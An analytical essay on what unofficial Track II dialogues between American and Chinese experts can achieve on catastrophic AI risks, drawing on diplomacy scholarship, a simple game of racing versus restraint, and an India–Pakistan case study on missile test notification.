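# What Track II dialogues can and cannot achieve on catastrophic AI risk

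## What Track II dialogues are and what is asked of them on AI

Track II dialogues are unofficial, organised policy talks between people from rival states who have some access to their own governments. Scholars, retired officials and scientists have held them for decades on subjects from nuclear disarmament to climate change, and in recent years a growing number of the dialogues have turned to artificial intelligence. Organisers hope that ideas worked out in private will reach policymakers. It is much less clear how often that happens and what it takes.

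In September 2026 American and Chinese experts were meeting often to discuss the dangers of AI while relations between their governments were poor, a contrast John Ruwitch described in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). In the weeks before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the Trump administration accused Chinese companies of stealing from leading US models through "distillation" (training a model on the output of a stronger one) and threatened sanctions. Beijing attacked American limits on chip exports. Yet that summer Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University, joined several unofficial AI discussions in Shanghai and Beijing and heard a sense of "shared vulnerability". Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, cites a count by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, of twelve unofficial AI safety dialogues between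 China and the West. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, though Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand.

### Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II

Participants in Track II dialogues do not represent a state and cannot commit one to anything, unlike those in Track I, the official talks between governments. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term Track II in the early 1980s, though the practice is older, according to *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (Global Brief, 2015), an essay by Peter Jones of the University of Ottawa. Jones thinks the word "diplomacy" in the name may have been a mistake, because it suggests that participants negotiate on somebody's behalf. Governments have worried about that impression. George Shultz, the US secretary of state for most of the 1980s,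 recalled more than once ordering officials to tell a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with some unofficial initiative.

Track 1.5 lies in between, with serving officials attending in a private capacity alongside unofficial experts. One such dialogue met for the third time in Beijing on 25 August 2026, hosted by the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee and the Asia Society, an American non-profit. Feng (2026), in *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*, reported about 40 participants, among them Chinese central and local officials, scholars and American business figures. AI was on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). Officials at these dialogues can still speak as they would at an official meeting. Liu Haixing, who heads the Party department that co-hosted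 the Beijing dialogue, used a speech there to praise the results the two countries had achieved by following their leaders' direction.

The typical Track II participant has left government but still knows people inside it. In April 2026 three Americans travelled to Shanghai and Beijing to discuss AI with Chinese researchers, officials and industry representatives, a trip they describe in *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026). Steven Kelly is a retired FBI agent who served twice on the staff of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and security policy. Mark Beall was the first director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Karson Elmgren has worked at OpenAI and at the research institute RAND. People like these can get officials to consider ideas they would ignore from a stranger. Jones points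 out that participants close to government carry ideas into it more easily but are also more likely to think as officials do, a problem practitioners call the "autonomy dilemma".

Foundations usually fund Track II dialogues, as do some governments, including the Scandinavian ones and the United States. The sums are small and mostly cover airfares and meeting rooms, but they still raise the suspicion that the funder sets the agenda. Jones therefore insists that organisers refuse money with conditions attached and disclose their funding sources.

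Most dialogues also forbid participants to quote one another by name. Under the Chatham House Rule, people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who else attended. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a background guide for the July 2026 meeting of another AI dialogue, says that this rule applies. Other dialogues are off the record. Sacks told NPR that people speak more candidly about sensitive subjects when they do not have to reach a public consensus. The rule also protects governments. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in a long-running AI dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability" over whatever comes out of it.

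Track II dialogues differ most in their purpose. Specialists call a dialogue "hard" Track II when participants try to work out the terms of a settlement that official negotiators could later take over. "Soft" Track II is an exchange of views through which each side learns how the other thinks and where its limits are. The Oslo talks between Israelis and Palestinians, which began unofficially and turned into a negotiation, were hard Track II. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in a US–China economic dialogue that includes AI, described a much softer aim to NPR, a "road map" of each side's views and likely reactions. Most US–China talks on AI look soft, although some produce joint texts. A soft dialogue has not failed just because it ends without an agreement.

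### The dangers under discussion and the usual request

Four dangers come up repeatedly in these talks. One is that terrorists or criminals could use AI to help make a biological or chemical weapon. Another is that attackers could use it to break into the computer systems that run power grids, hospitals and other essential services. A third is loss of control, which Kelly, Beall and Elmgren define as the risk that advanced AI systems become too autonomous and too capable for people to oversee and correct reliably. The last is escalation, in which military use of AI could push a crisis between the United States and China into a war that neither intended, in the worst case a nuclear one.

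The two countries share an interest in preventing all four, but some are easier to discuss than others. According to a commentary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, official talks are most likely to produce early results on misuse, especially cyber and biological misuse. It adds that experts have already discussed many of these questions in unofficial dialogues, and that the main obstacle now is more political than technical. If that is right, another round of expert discussion may add little until relations improve.

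People usually hope these talks will produce a confidence-building measure, a step that makes a rival's conduct easier to predict without limiting its forces much. For example, a telephone line between two defence ministries lets a minister who sees something alarming ask about it before reacting. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues for starting with such measures because states almost never begin with a full set of rules for a new technology and instead build up from narrow, practical steps to reduce risk. For AI, the Tsinghua commentary suggests agreeing on which kinds of critical infrastructure deserve protection and drawing up a voluntary list of unacceptable AI cyber activities.

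Researchers also want the unofficial talks to address topics before governments do. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, by Siddiqui and colleagues, recommends that Track II participants take up new approaches to safety, especially where American and Chinese views may already overlap. Edelman explains that officials might welcome this because they do not have time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies of every question, and they rely on outsiders who do. Kennedy expects less. He told NPR that Track II can gain time and prepare the ground, but that it needs some support from both governments to work and cannot make up for a lack of leadership.

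### Five levels of result

A changed mind and a working hotline are both results of a sort, and an assessment that lumps them together will mislead. It helps to separate five levels:

1. Participants change their views.
2. Both sides describe a danger alike.
3. A joint proposal exists.
4. Governments adopt it.
5. It holds in a crisis.

Evidence for the lowest level comes mostly from the participants themselves. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general active in talks on military AI, told NPR about hearing for the first time from the Chinese side that AI was too important not to discuss, even from people who felt their country was behind. Such impressions are useful, but news about AI might have changed the same minds without any meeting. There is also a selection problem. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked thirteen people to rate twelve possible topics for official talks on AI safety.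 The six from Track II and AI safety circles thought progress more feasible on nearly every topic than the seven former officials did. Taking part may make people more hopeful, or hopeful people may be more likely to take part. We can't tell which from a poll of thirteen people whom Kimmel found through professional contacts and referrals.

To agree on a description of a danger, the two sides must mean the same thing by the words they use. In July 2026 Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable", a phrase an American safety researcher could endorse, but Kimmel warns that such terms can also mean protecting China's own technology and national security against foreign threats. It is also hard to tell from outside whether the two sides agree about loss of control. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after China's main AI conference in July, judged that Chinese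 regulators cared chiefly about controlling content and that proposals built on loss-of-control scenarios were unlikely to get far. By September, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, was reporting that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk. The regulator's views may have changed, or only its vocabulary. A better test of agreement is whether the two sides name the same causes and would treat the same events as warning signs.

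The third level, a joint proposal, is the easiest to check because it leaves a document. In October 2025, former officials and experts from the United States and China met off the record in Beijing for four days and still published a common text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Such a text shows what a group of private individuals could sign, but not that either government would sign it.

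Adoption means that governments take up the proposal as their own in a statement, a rule or a treaty. An adopted proposal can still prove ineffective. In 2015 Presidents Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage. The promise depended on intent, and neither side trusted the other to judge it. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable.

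Few measures face the fifth test, and some that do fail it. The US and Chinese governments had accepted a telephone link between their defence ministries for emergencies. When a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States in 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to use the link to reach his counterpart, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. An incident line for AI could fail in the same way.

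A result at one level does not guarantee a result at the next, and governments can adopt a measure that no dialogue proposed. The levels therefore describe how far an idea got, but not who or what was responsible.

### Why credit is hard to assign

China cut off military talks with the United States in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Sarah Beran, the senior China official on the National Security Council at the time, told NPR that American officials floated ideas in Track II meetings about the level and topics of renewed talks, then took them back into formal channels and negotiated. President Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks in 2023. This is unusually good testimony because Beran was there and describes the process step by step, though she has some interest in the story because she is about to lead the National Committee, which runs Track II dialogues.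 But her account describes a government using a dialogue to pass along its own ideas, rather than getting new ones from it.

In 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan says that "years of quiet dialogue" in Track II made this possible. That may be right, but Shanahan took part in the dialogue, and a participant's word cannot show that the two leaders would have failed to agree without it, since both had strong reasons to want the agreement.

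The confidentiality that lets people speak freely in Track II dialogues also hides evidence of the dialogues' influence. Outsiders seldom know who proposed an idea or which official later read about it. A government can deny its link to a dialogue whether the dialogue failed or influenced policy, so it never has to admit borrowing an idea. Some officials prefer not to admit it. Jones observes that bureaucracies are wary of outside ideas and fear losing control of an issue. Official silence about a dialogue is therefore weak evidence that it had no effect.

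Much of the public record comes from people with a reason to report success. Organisers have to justify the next grant, and sympathetic writers repeat their claims. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, credits unofficial consensus statements with informing official negotiations. Tech Policy Press's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* says the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue helped lay the groundwork for an official meeting on AI in Geneva. Ryan Hass, a participant in that dialogue, has called the Biden administration's one official AI dialogue with China "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared. Both accounts could be true if the unofficial talks helped bring the meeting about but did little to make it go well.

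The hardest problem is working out what would have happened without the dialogue. Jones says that Track II ideas have the most influence at the rare moments when officials are looking for a new approach, but those are also the moments when officials are most likely to find one on their own. Experts and governments also read the same news, and an alarming AI incident can push both towards the same proposal within weeks, so the experts publishing first is weak evidence that they influenced the government. Official talks can also affect unofficial ones. *Talking to the Enemy* (Kaye 2007), a study of dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia, found that the lack of progress in official Arab–Israeli peace talks had held back the unofficial ones.

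Westerners and Iranians met unofficially for years before the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and some of them later worked on the official negotiations. Jones thinks these dialogues probably did not cause the deal, but is certain that they left the negotiators familiar enough with each other's concerns to see that a deal was possible. Even that smaller claim needs evidence from outside the dialogues. Researchers can sometimes find it through process tracing, which follows documents, dates and testimony step by step to test whether one event caused another. The strongest evidence would be an official paper from before the dialogues that sets out a different policy, and testimony from an official who has nothing to gain and remembers where the new policy came from.

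## Theories of how unofficial talk can change state policy

Researchers need a theory of how unofficial talks relate to policy to know which steps to trace, and there are two main ones. According to the influence theory, participants take home what they learn in a dialogue, and officials eventually act on it. According to the sceptical theory, a government decides for its own reasons that it wants an agreement, then finds unofficial talks a convenient way to prepare one. Meetings would come before agreements under both theories, so researchers cannot use the order of events to decide between them.

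The influence theory depends on transfer, the passage of ideas or contacts from a dialogue into official policy. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023), a review for the United States Institute of Peace, notes that all dialogues aim to change the participants first and then, through them, their societies. It also calls some of the evidence on dialogues "dubious". Organisers have firm beliefs about what makes transfer work. But *Oslo and Its Aftermath* (Çuhadar and Dayton, 2012), which draws on interviews with people who ran Israeli–Palestinian projects, concludes that nobody had yet validated those beliefs and that the organisers did little planning for transfer.

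### Kaye's three stages

Dalia Dassa Kaye's *Talking to the Enemy* sets out the influence theory as three stages, which she calls socialisation, filtering and policy adjustment.

In the socialisation stage, outside experts, often Western, bring together a small group of influential people, including military officers, and introduce them to new ideas about security. The aim is more modest than friendship. Kaye found that participants could come to see value in cooperating with a rival they still disliked, and that some went home with a worse opinion of the other side than before. A researcher could look for socialisation by comparing what participants said and wrote before and after the dialogues. New vocabulary is the easiest change to find, and Kaye counts it as a success that senior Iranian advisers gave talks echoing the language of the dialogues. But it is weak evidence, since an adviser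 may use a phrase only because foreigners like hearing it. A participant arguing at home for an unpopular step is better evidence, because doing so could hurt their standing.

Filtering spreads the ideas to people who were not in the room, through the press, parliament, schools and citizens' groups. A researcher would look for signs of it in places such as parliamentary questions or the work of new local research centres. Kaye calls this stage the weak link. Governments that lack legitimacy have reason to fear it, because domestic opponents can use any cooperation with an enemy against them, above all if it looks like a Western project. Ideas therefore travel further when local elites see them as serving their own interests and adapt them to local conditions. This makes influence hard to measure, because the more thoroughly participants adapt an idea, the fewer traces of the dialogue remain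 in it.

In the last stage, policy adjustment, governments change something tangible, such as a military doctrine, an arms control arrangement or a political agreement. Researchers can usually date such a change and read its text. Kaye found no extensive shifts of this kind, but she found dialogues that influenced official thinking and smaller security initiatives, mostly in South Asia.

The stages need not come in order. A participant who later becomes a minister or ambassador can take ideas into government without any filtering, so Kaye advises organisers to consider inviting people who are hostile at first but may later hold office. She also expects any notable influence to take a long time. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a supporter can always say that a dialogue with no results needs more time.

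### Access, patrons and timing

Kaye's stages describe how ideas reach policy, but not why some do and most do not. Other researchers have proposed three explanations: the participants' closeness to government, the support of a senior politician, and the idea's timing.

Participants who are close to government gain influence but lose independence, a problem called the autonomy dilemma. Herman Kraft's essay on the dilemma (2000, republished in Ball and Kwa's *Assessing Track 2 Diplomacy in the Asia-Pacific Region*, 2010) gives examples of this loss. In 1997 some members of ASEAN-ISIS, a network of Southeast Asian research institutes, drafted a statement criticising Hun Sen's coup in Cambodia. Other members objected that it broke the principle of non-interference, and the network never issued it, though some foreign ministers saw the draft. The founders of CSCAP, a wider Asia-Pacific body created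 in 1993, had thought an unofficial forum would be a safe place to discuss Taiwan with China, but China joined on condition that nobody would ever raise the subject.

In return, CSCAP gained access to the region's official security forum. By 2009, Kraft observed, its study groups' reports had a prominent place in some of the forum's meetings, and officials regularly invited its chairs to attend. Activist meetings have the opposite problem, because their participants can speak their minds but lack an audience able and willing to act on what they say. Kraft once hoped that experts and activists could meet and make up for each other's weaknesses, but in 2009 he conceded that people in unofficial diplomacy might have to accept the dilemma.

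If Kraft is right, the dialogues with the best access will be the least likely to propose anything officials were not already considering. Their proposals will become policy more often, but each adopted proposal will be weaker evidence that the dialogue influenced policy. A count of adopted proposals would therefore overstate what well-connected dialogues achieve.

Hussein Agha, Shai Feldman, Ahmad Khalidi and Zeev Schiff put more weight on politicians. Their 2003 book on Middle East dialogues distinguishes the sponsors who organise the meetings from the leaders who decide policy, and places between them a group it calls mentors. Waging Nonviolence's *Track II Diplomacy* (2024) describes mentors as political leaders below the highest level who do not necessarily attend the meetings. A mentor can take an idea to the leader when the leader is receptive, which a professor returning from a conference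 cannot usually do. According to a review in Middle East Quarterly, *Track-II Diplomacy* (2004), Agha and his colleagues regard the participants' relationship with their national leadership as the decisive element. They want participants to have the leadership's trust and access to it while keeping some distance, which is a middle position in Kraft's dilemma.

The book's strength is that its two Israeli and two Palestinian authors reached shared conclusions. Its drawback is that they took part in some of the talks, according to the Belfer Center's *Track-II Diplomacy*, the book's publicity page. Their claim about mentors can still be tested. If a mentor matters, an idea should advance when the mentor gains office and stall when the mentor loses it, even if nothing else about the conflict has changed.

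The third explanation is timing. David Capie, in *When does track two matter?* (2010), studied ASEAN-ISIS and CSCAP through interviews, documents and his own observation of meetings. He found little evidence that they had brought about the institutional change that other scholars credited to them, and persuasive evidence that their influence had declined. He concluded that scholars had neglected the conditions unofficial networks need to pass on their ideas. Jones's observation that officials listen mostly when they are looking for a new approach suggests that one such condition is that the existing policy no longer seems to be working.

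An earlier study, Simon's *Evaluating Track II Approaches to Security Diplomacy in the Asia Pacific* (2001), judged CSCAP more favorably. Simon used CSCAP to test the idea of an epistemic community, a network of experts whose shared knowledge gives them influence over governments. In this account, experts are useful because they can take up questions that officials find too sensitive or premature. Simon found some support for the idea in innovation, early warning and consensus building. In 2001 the official forum also adopted a working definition of preventive diplomacy that a CSCAP group had drafted. Simon and Capie disagree less than they seem to, because getting a definition onto an official agenda is a much smaller achievement than changing how governments run their institutions.

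Scholars of peace negotiations also consider timing, and call a conflict "ripe" when both sides are stuck in a stalemate that hurts them. Ian Anderson, a student of Jones's, interviewed veterans of unofficial Israeli–Palestinian talks for *What is the Future of Track II Diplomacy in the Israeli-Palestinian Conflict?* (2009). Some complained that joint documents go unused. Others valued the documents as ready material for negotiators when the time is right, and one spoke of a "delay mechanism". Anderson adds that a dialogue might itself help create a ripe moment by persuading influential people that a change of policy is possible. Preparing documents for later use is a reasonable purpose for a dialogue, but an unused document, however good, is not evidence of influence.

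### The sceptical case

The sceptical theory is that governments use unofficial talks to explore deals with enemies, even when it looks as though private citizens had the idea and persuaded their government. Sending a diplomat is risky for a leader because the meeting itself may look like a concession. Sending a professor or a retired general is safer because the leader can disown them if the press finds out. The leader can still approve the participants, let them know what to explore and read their reports. If the other side responds well, officials take over.

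In some past cases, political leaders have used unofficial talks for their own purposes. After the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, the Palestine Liberation Organization wanted recognition as a negotiating partner, and Anderson, drawing on Agha and colleagues, writes that its leaders supported and supervised early unofficial contacts with Israelis. Israeli governments used unofficial talks to check what they were hearing in other channels. Agha and colleagues list sending messages and advancing tactical interests among the functions such talks have served. Sarah Beran similarly describes American officials floating ideas through Track II before military talks with China resumed in 2023.

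The sceptical theory also explains what happens when governments do not want a deal. Inclusive Peace (2023) studied women's efforts to pass ideas from unofficial to official talks in Yemen and Syria, and found that they had largely failed. The main obstacle was that the official negotiations had stalled, so despite the women's efforts, no official process could take up their ideas. One participant in Syria said, "If there is no track one, it is difficult to see the end product."

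Sceptics can also question whether trust, which socialisation supposedly builds, has to come before political agreement. Dartmouth's *Former Envoy Says Decades of Middle East Policy Went ‘Amiss’* (2026) reports that Robert Malley, a former American envoy and Agha's co-author, thinks it does not. He expects trust to come once the two peoples have found a way to coexist. Kaye herself makes a similar point in *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy* (2013). Reconciliation between France and Germany after the Second World War, she writes, began because they thought cooperation useful, not because the French suddenly discovered that they liked Germans. If interests came before trust in the best-known success, a dialogue that makes people like each other may be working on the wrong thing.

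A policy may also match an unofficial recommendation by coincidence. Ball and Kwa report one estimate that the Asia-Pacific region alone had more than 150 unofficial security channels by the late 2000s. With so many groups issuing recommendations, almost any policy a government adopts will resemble something that one of them recommended, and organisers remember the match and forget the recommendations that governments did not adopt.

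Stone (2011) notes that even liberal theorists, who see think tanks as useful for cooperation between governments, treat them as secondary actors that follow the preferences of states. The theorists who give expert networks a larger role are mainly constructivists, who think that ideas and identities shape what states want.

The sceptical theory has weak points too. A leader may want a deal without knowing what its terms should be, or one ministry may want a deal when another does not. Unofficial experts can matter in both situations even if they did not create the wish for an agreement. The theory also leaves more room for unofficial talks to matter than its supporters tend to notice. If leaders use deniable talks because official ones are too dangerous, some deals might never happen without the talks, even though the talks changed nobody's mind. Some of the studies that Çuhadar and Dayton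 reviewed fit this middle position. They found that Israeli–Palestinian dialogues had contributed to official negotiations mostly by helping the process along, and less by shaping the outcome.

### An illustration: two states deciding whether to race

A simple game with invented numbers makes the dispute more precise. Two states must each choose whether to race ahead with a dangerous technology or hold back, and neither sees the other's choice in time to react. The table gives the payoffs, with the first state's listed first in each cell.

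| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **First state restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First state races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best result for both states, but a state that restrains alone gets the worst one. Each state's choice therefore depends on the probability *p* it assigns to its rival restraining. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when *p* is at least 2/3.

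Suppose the first state initially thinks the rival is equally likely to race or restrain. With *p* at 0.5, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so it races. If a dialogue then raises *p* to 0.7, restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so it restrains. The dialogue has changed the state's policy without changing what it wants, but the margin is so thin that a single alarming intelligence report could reverse the choice. If a dialogue instead raised *p* from 0.2 to 0.4, opinion would shift by the same amount but the state would still race. A researcher could therefore find real socialisation and no effect on policy.

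Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint at every probability. Even a state certain that its rival would show restraint would race, because 5 is more than 4, so reassurance cannot change its choice. This is close to how sceptics see the world, and if it describes the actual situation, they are right that goodwill makes no difference.

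A dialogue could still matter there by changing a state's estimate of the payoffs. If experts convinced a government that the winner of an AI race may lose control of what it built, the government might lower the value it places on racing alone from 5 to 3. It would then be back in the first game, where reassurance can work. In that situation, promises are worth discussing only after there is a shared understanding of the danger.

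### Why assurances prove little

The first game has a flaw that the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990. Suppose the rival's representatives promise in a dialogue that their country will restrain itself. If the rival does plan to restrain itself, it wants the first state to do the same, because it then gets 4 instead of 0. But a rival that plans to race also wants the first state to restrain itself, because it then gets 3 instead of 2. The rival has reason to make the same promise whether or not it is honest, so the promise carries no information and the first state should keep its estimate of *p* at 0.5. Game theorists call messages like this cheap talk, meaning that the sender gives up nothing by sending them and isn't bound by them.

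In the first game, mutual restraint is worth 4 to the rival and racing alone is worth 3, so a rival that expects the first state to believe its promise does best by keeping it. Two states that both have these payoffs could use a conversation to settle on restraint. But neither knows the other's payoffs, and a rival for whom racing alone is worth 5 would make the same promise and break it.

Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, argues that a state can reassure its rival by sending a costly signal, which is an action that an untrustworthy state would not be willing to take. A signal that is equally costly for honest and deceptive states may not be enough. Suppose that in the game both sides would race without a signal and get 2 each. An honest rival that persuades the first state to restrain gets 4, a gain of 2. A rival that would get 5 from racing alone gains 3 by deceiving the first state.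 If the signal lowers both types' payoffs equally, any loss large enough to deter the deceiver also deters the honest state, so the signal has to lower the deceiver's payoff more. Opening a site to inspectors can work this way, because it does little harm to a state with nothing to hide and a great deal to one that is secretly racing there. Kydd's main historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev, whose concessions in the late 1980s, including large cuts in Soviet conventional forces, helped persuade Western governments that he meant what he said.

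Participants in Track II dialogues cannot send signals like these, because they have no forces to cut and no state facilities to open. They can help design such signals and find out in advance whether the other side would understand them, which matters because a signal that the rival misreads is wasted. Participants who sign an unpopular joint statement do suffer for it, which shows that they are sincere but is weak evidence of their governments' sincerity.

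The other answer is to make claims that the listener can check. If Chinese researchers report that a certain test reveals a dangerous ability in AI models, American researchers don't have to trust them, because they can run the test on their own models and soon discover whether the claim is false. This works much better for facts about technology than for intentions, which can't be tested in this way. A state that refuses to show its evidence may be hiding something dangerous or protecting ordinary commercial and military secrets, and outsiders can't tell which from the refusal alone. Still, Aumann's objection applies much less to shared evidence than to promises. Unofficial experts therefore have a better chance of agreeing on how a danger arises than of convincing each other that their governments will act well.

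### Observations that would separate the two theories

Since both theories expect talks to precede agreements, useful evidence has to be something that one of them would struggle to explain.

Distinctive details are a good place to start when tracing a dialogue's influence on a treaty. Hotlines are such a common idea that finding one in a dialogue report and later in a treaty is weak evidence of influence. If the treaty contains an unusual procedure or an odd phrase that the group seems to have invented, coincidence is unlikely. Officials could still have planted the idea in the dialogue to see how the other side would react. Dated government drafts or a participant's notes showing who raised the idea would settle that.

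Researchers can also test the sceptical theory by looking at periods when leaders did not want a deal. If the theory is right, no idea from unofficial talks should enter policy during those periods. An idea that changed the conduct of a hostile or indifferent government would be strong evidence of influence, especially if officials had first opposed it and changed their minds after a participant briefed them. Evidence that a leader had told aides to seek an agreement before approving the list of participants would support the sceptical theory.

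Changes of leader offer another test. If a policy ends as soon as the leader who wanted it leaves office, the leader's wishes probably explain it. If officials who attended dialogues maintain it under a successor who did not favour it, socialisation helps explain it. Promotion can confound this test, because leaders who want a deal tend to appoint people who have already met the other side.

The most demanding test is a comparison with governments that wanted an agreement but had no unofficial talks to prepare it. If they reached similar terms about as fast, the dialogues elsewhere added little. If they stalled because nobody had worked out the details or knew what the other side could accept, the dialogues did something official diplomacy had not. Few studies make this comparison. Çuhadar and Dayton found that most research on unofficial talks describes a single initiative or conflict, usually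 without comparing it with any other.

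## Case evidence from India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have fought repeatedly since British rule ended in 1947, mostly over Kashmir. A ceasefire line called the Line of Control divides the territory between them. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Unofficial contacts were already extensive by then, and *Non-Official Dialogue between India and Pakistan* (Shah 1997) counted more than forty initiatives in South Asia. Kaye drew most of her examples of influence from the region, and the two governments have signed several confidence-building measures, so India and Pakistan should be a favorable case for the influence theory.

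### Advance notice of missile tests

The most widely cited success is an agreement of October 2005 in which each government promised to warn the other before testing a ballistic missile. Without a warning, a test in a tense week can look like the start of an attack, and the two countries are so close that officials would have only minutes to decide. Kaye credits workshops that the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, ran from 1991, but her source is Michael Krepon, who co-founded the centre. Stimson goes further in *Stimson's South Asia Programming to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, saying that it "midwifed" every measure the two governments had agreed.

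Stimson's work in South Asia cannot have led to all the measures it lists, because some were in place before that work began in 1992. The list includes hotlines between senior officers and advance notice of military exercises. The two armies set up their hotline after the 1971 war, and the governments signed the agreement on exercises in April 1991, according to *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a history of launch notifications (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026). Stimson's work could have led only to later measures, such as the missile agreement.

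Even in that case, officials could have found the idea elsewhere. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1988 to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, and diplomats in New Delhi and Islamabad could have read that agreement without attending a workshop. Stimson describes its own programme as a menu of such Cold War measures.

In *Prospects for Indian and Pakistani Arms Control and Confidence-Building Measures*, Feroz Hassan Khan (2010), a retired Pakistani brigadier, gives unofficial talks little role in what happened next. He describes eight months of official talks after the 1998 nuclear tests, with Strobe Talbott, the US deputy secretary of state, leading the American side. The Americans proposed limits on nuclear forces and missile tests. Pakistan responded with its own plan, which tied nuclear restraint to limits on conventional forces and included notice of missile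 tests as a minor item. India rejected the plan because it wanted to keep its superiority in conventional forces.

The idea of giving notice of missile tests survived the rejection. In February 1999 the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, met his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif, in Lahore. In a memorandum signed there, which appears in NTI's *Lahore Declaration*, the two sides promised to give each other notice of ballistic missile tests and to conclude an agreement on it. Khan recalls that the leaders gave their officials ten days to settle the text. He concludes that South Asia has plenty of ideas for confidence-building measures and that political will is what counts.

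Khan had no obvious reason to play down unofficial work, because he did some himself. *A Missile Stability Regime for South Asia*, which he wrote with Rajen and Vannoni (2004), used ideas from a Stimson workshop held in May 2003. Its publisher, the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, had also issued a paper on missile control in South Asia in 1998, four months before Lahore, but Talbott's talks had already begun that summer.

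The Lahore promise went unfulfilled for more than six years. Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control near Kargil within months of the summit, a long military standoff followed in 2001–02, and official talks on nuclear measures did not properly resume until 2004. Unofficial work had its best chance to matter in these years, by keeping the idea in circulation while officials were not discussing it. The clearest possible route for that influence is the 2003 workshop and the paper that followed. The paper came out in June 2004, the same month India handed Pakistan a draft agreement, so it was too late to shape that draft. The workshop was early enough, but it would have had to influence officials in New Delhi, and Khan was Pakistani.

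A minister told India's Parliament that officials had settled the text of the missile notification agreement in August 2005. When it was signed, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that it stemmed from the Lahore memorandum, which the agreement's preamble also mentions. The Diplomat (2022) called missile notification Lahore's one unambiguous success.

The signed *Agreement on Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles* requires each side to give at least three days' notice of a five-day window in which it intends to test a surface-to-surface ballistic missile from land or sea. The launch site and flight path must stay at least 40 kilometres from the border and the Line of Control, and the planned impact area at least 75 kilometres. (Some summaries give 70.) The foreign ministries and embassies pass on the notices and keep them confidential. Each country also issues the usual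 warnings to aircraft and ships. The two sides must review the agreement every year, and either can leave with six months' notice.

The distances are the best place to look for unofficial influence, because the American–Soviet agreement of 1988 contained nothing like them and somebody had to work them out for South Asia. Stimson claims credit but cites no earlier unofficial paper with the same figures. Military staffs knew where their own test ranges were and could have produced the figures just as easily.

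The governments decided what to leave out of the agreement. It does not cover cruise missiles, and Pakistan tested its first one five days after officials had settled the text. A Pakistani embassy official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *India, Pakistan Sign Missile Notification Pact* attributed the narrow scope to reservations on both sides.

Officials have praised Krepon, but their praise is not independent. In a Stimson Center memorial volume (2022), Polly Nayak writes warmly of his efforts in South Asia, but she was a Stimson fellow as well as a former senior US intelligence official. The strongest missing evidence is testimony from the Indian officials who wrote the 2004 draft. On current evidence, the workshops probably made more people in both countries familiar with the idea of advance notice of missile tests, and they may have helped keep it alive between 1999 and 2004.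 But the prime ministers' promise at Lahore explains the agreement well enough without the workshops.

### Proposals that went part of the way

Nuclear risk reduction centres are offices, one in each capital, whose staff exchange notices and clarify alarming events over a dedicated link. The United States and the Soviet Union opened theirs in the late 1980s. In 2003 and 2004 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tried to interest India and Pakistan in the idea. Kaye reports that 17 participants met three times and that the organisers timed their report for the official talks.

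The organisers had followed the usual advice about access and timing, and had a specific proposal ready just as officials began talks. In June 2004 the officials agreed to improve the military hotline and to set up a secure one between the two foreign secretaries, the senior civil servants in the foreign ministries, but they did not agree to the centres. Hotlines do part of a centre's job, so the report may have encouraged the agreement, but the Lahore memorandum had already called for better hotlines. Khan was still recommending a risk reduction centre in 2010, and the Stimson Center's policy memo *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* was still recommending centres in 2024.

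The Balusa Group, an unofficial circle of well-connected Indians, Pakistanis and Americans, promoted a gas pipeline across Pakistan to India so that Pakistan would earn transit fees and both countries would have something to lose from a war. Energy experts had already been discussing a pipeline from Iran since at least 1989. Governments held official talks on one in the 2000s, but India had stopped attending by 2009 over prices and security. The mutual dependence that made the pipeline politically attractive was also its main risk for India, because Pakistan could have shut off the gas in a crisis.

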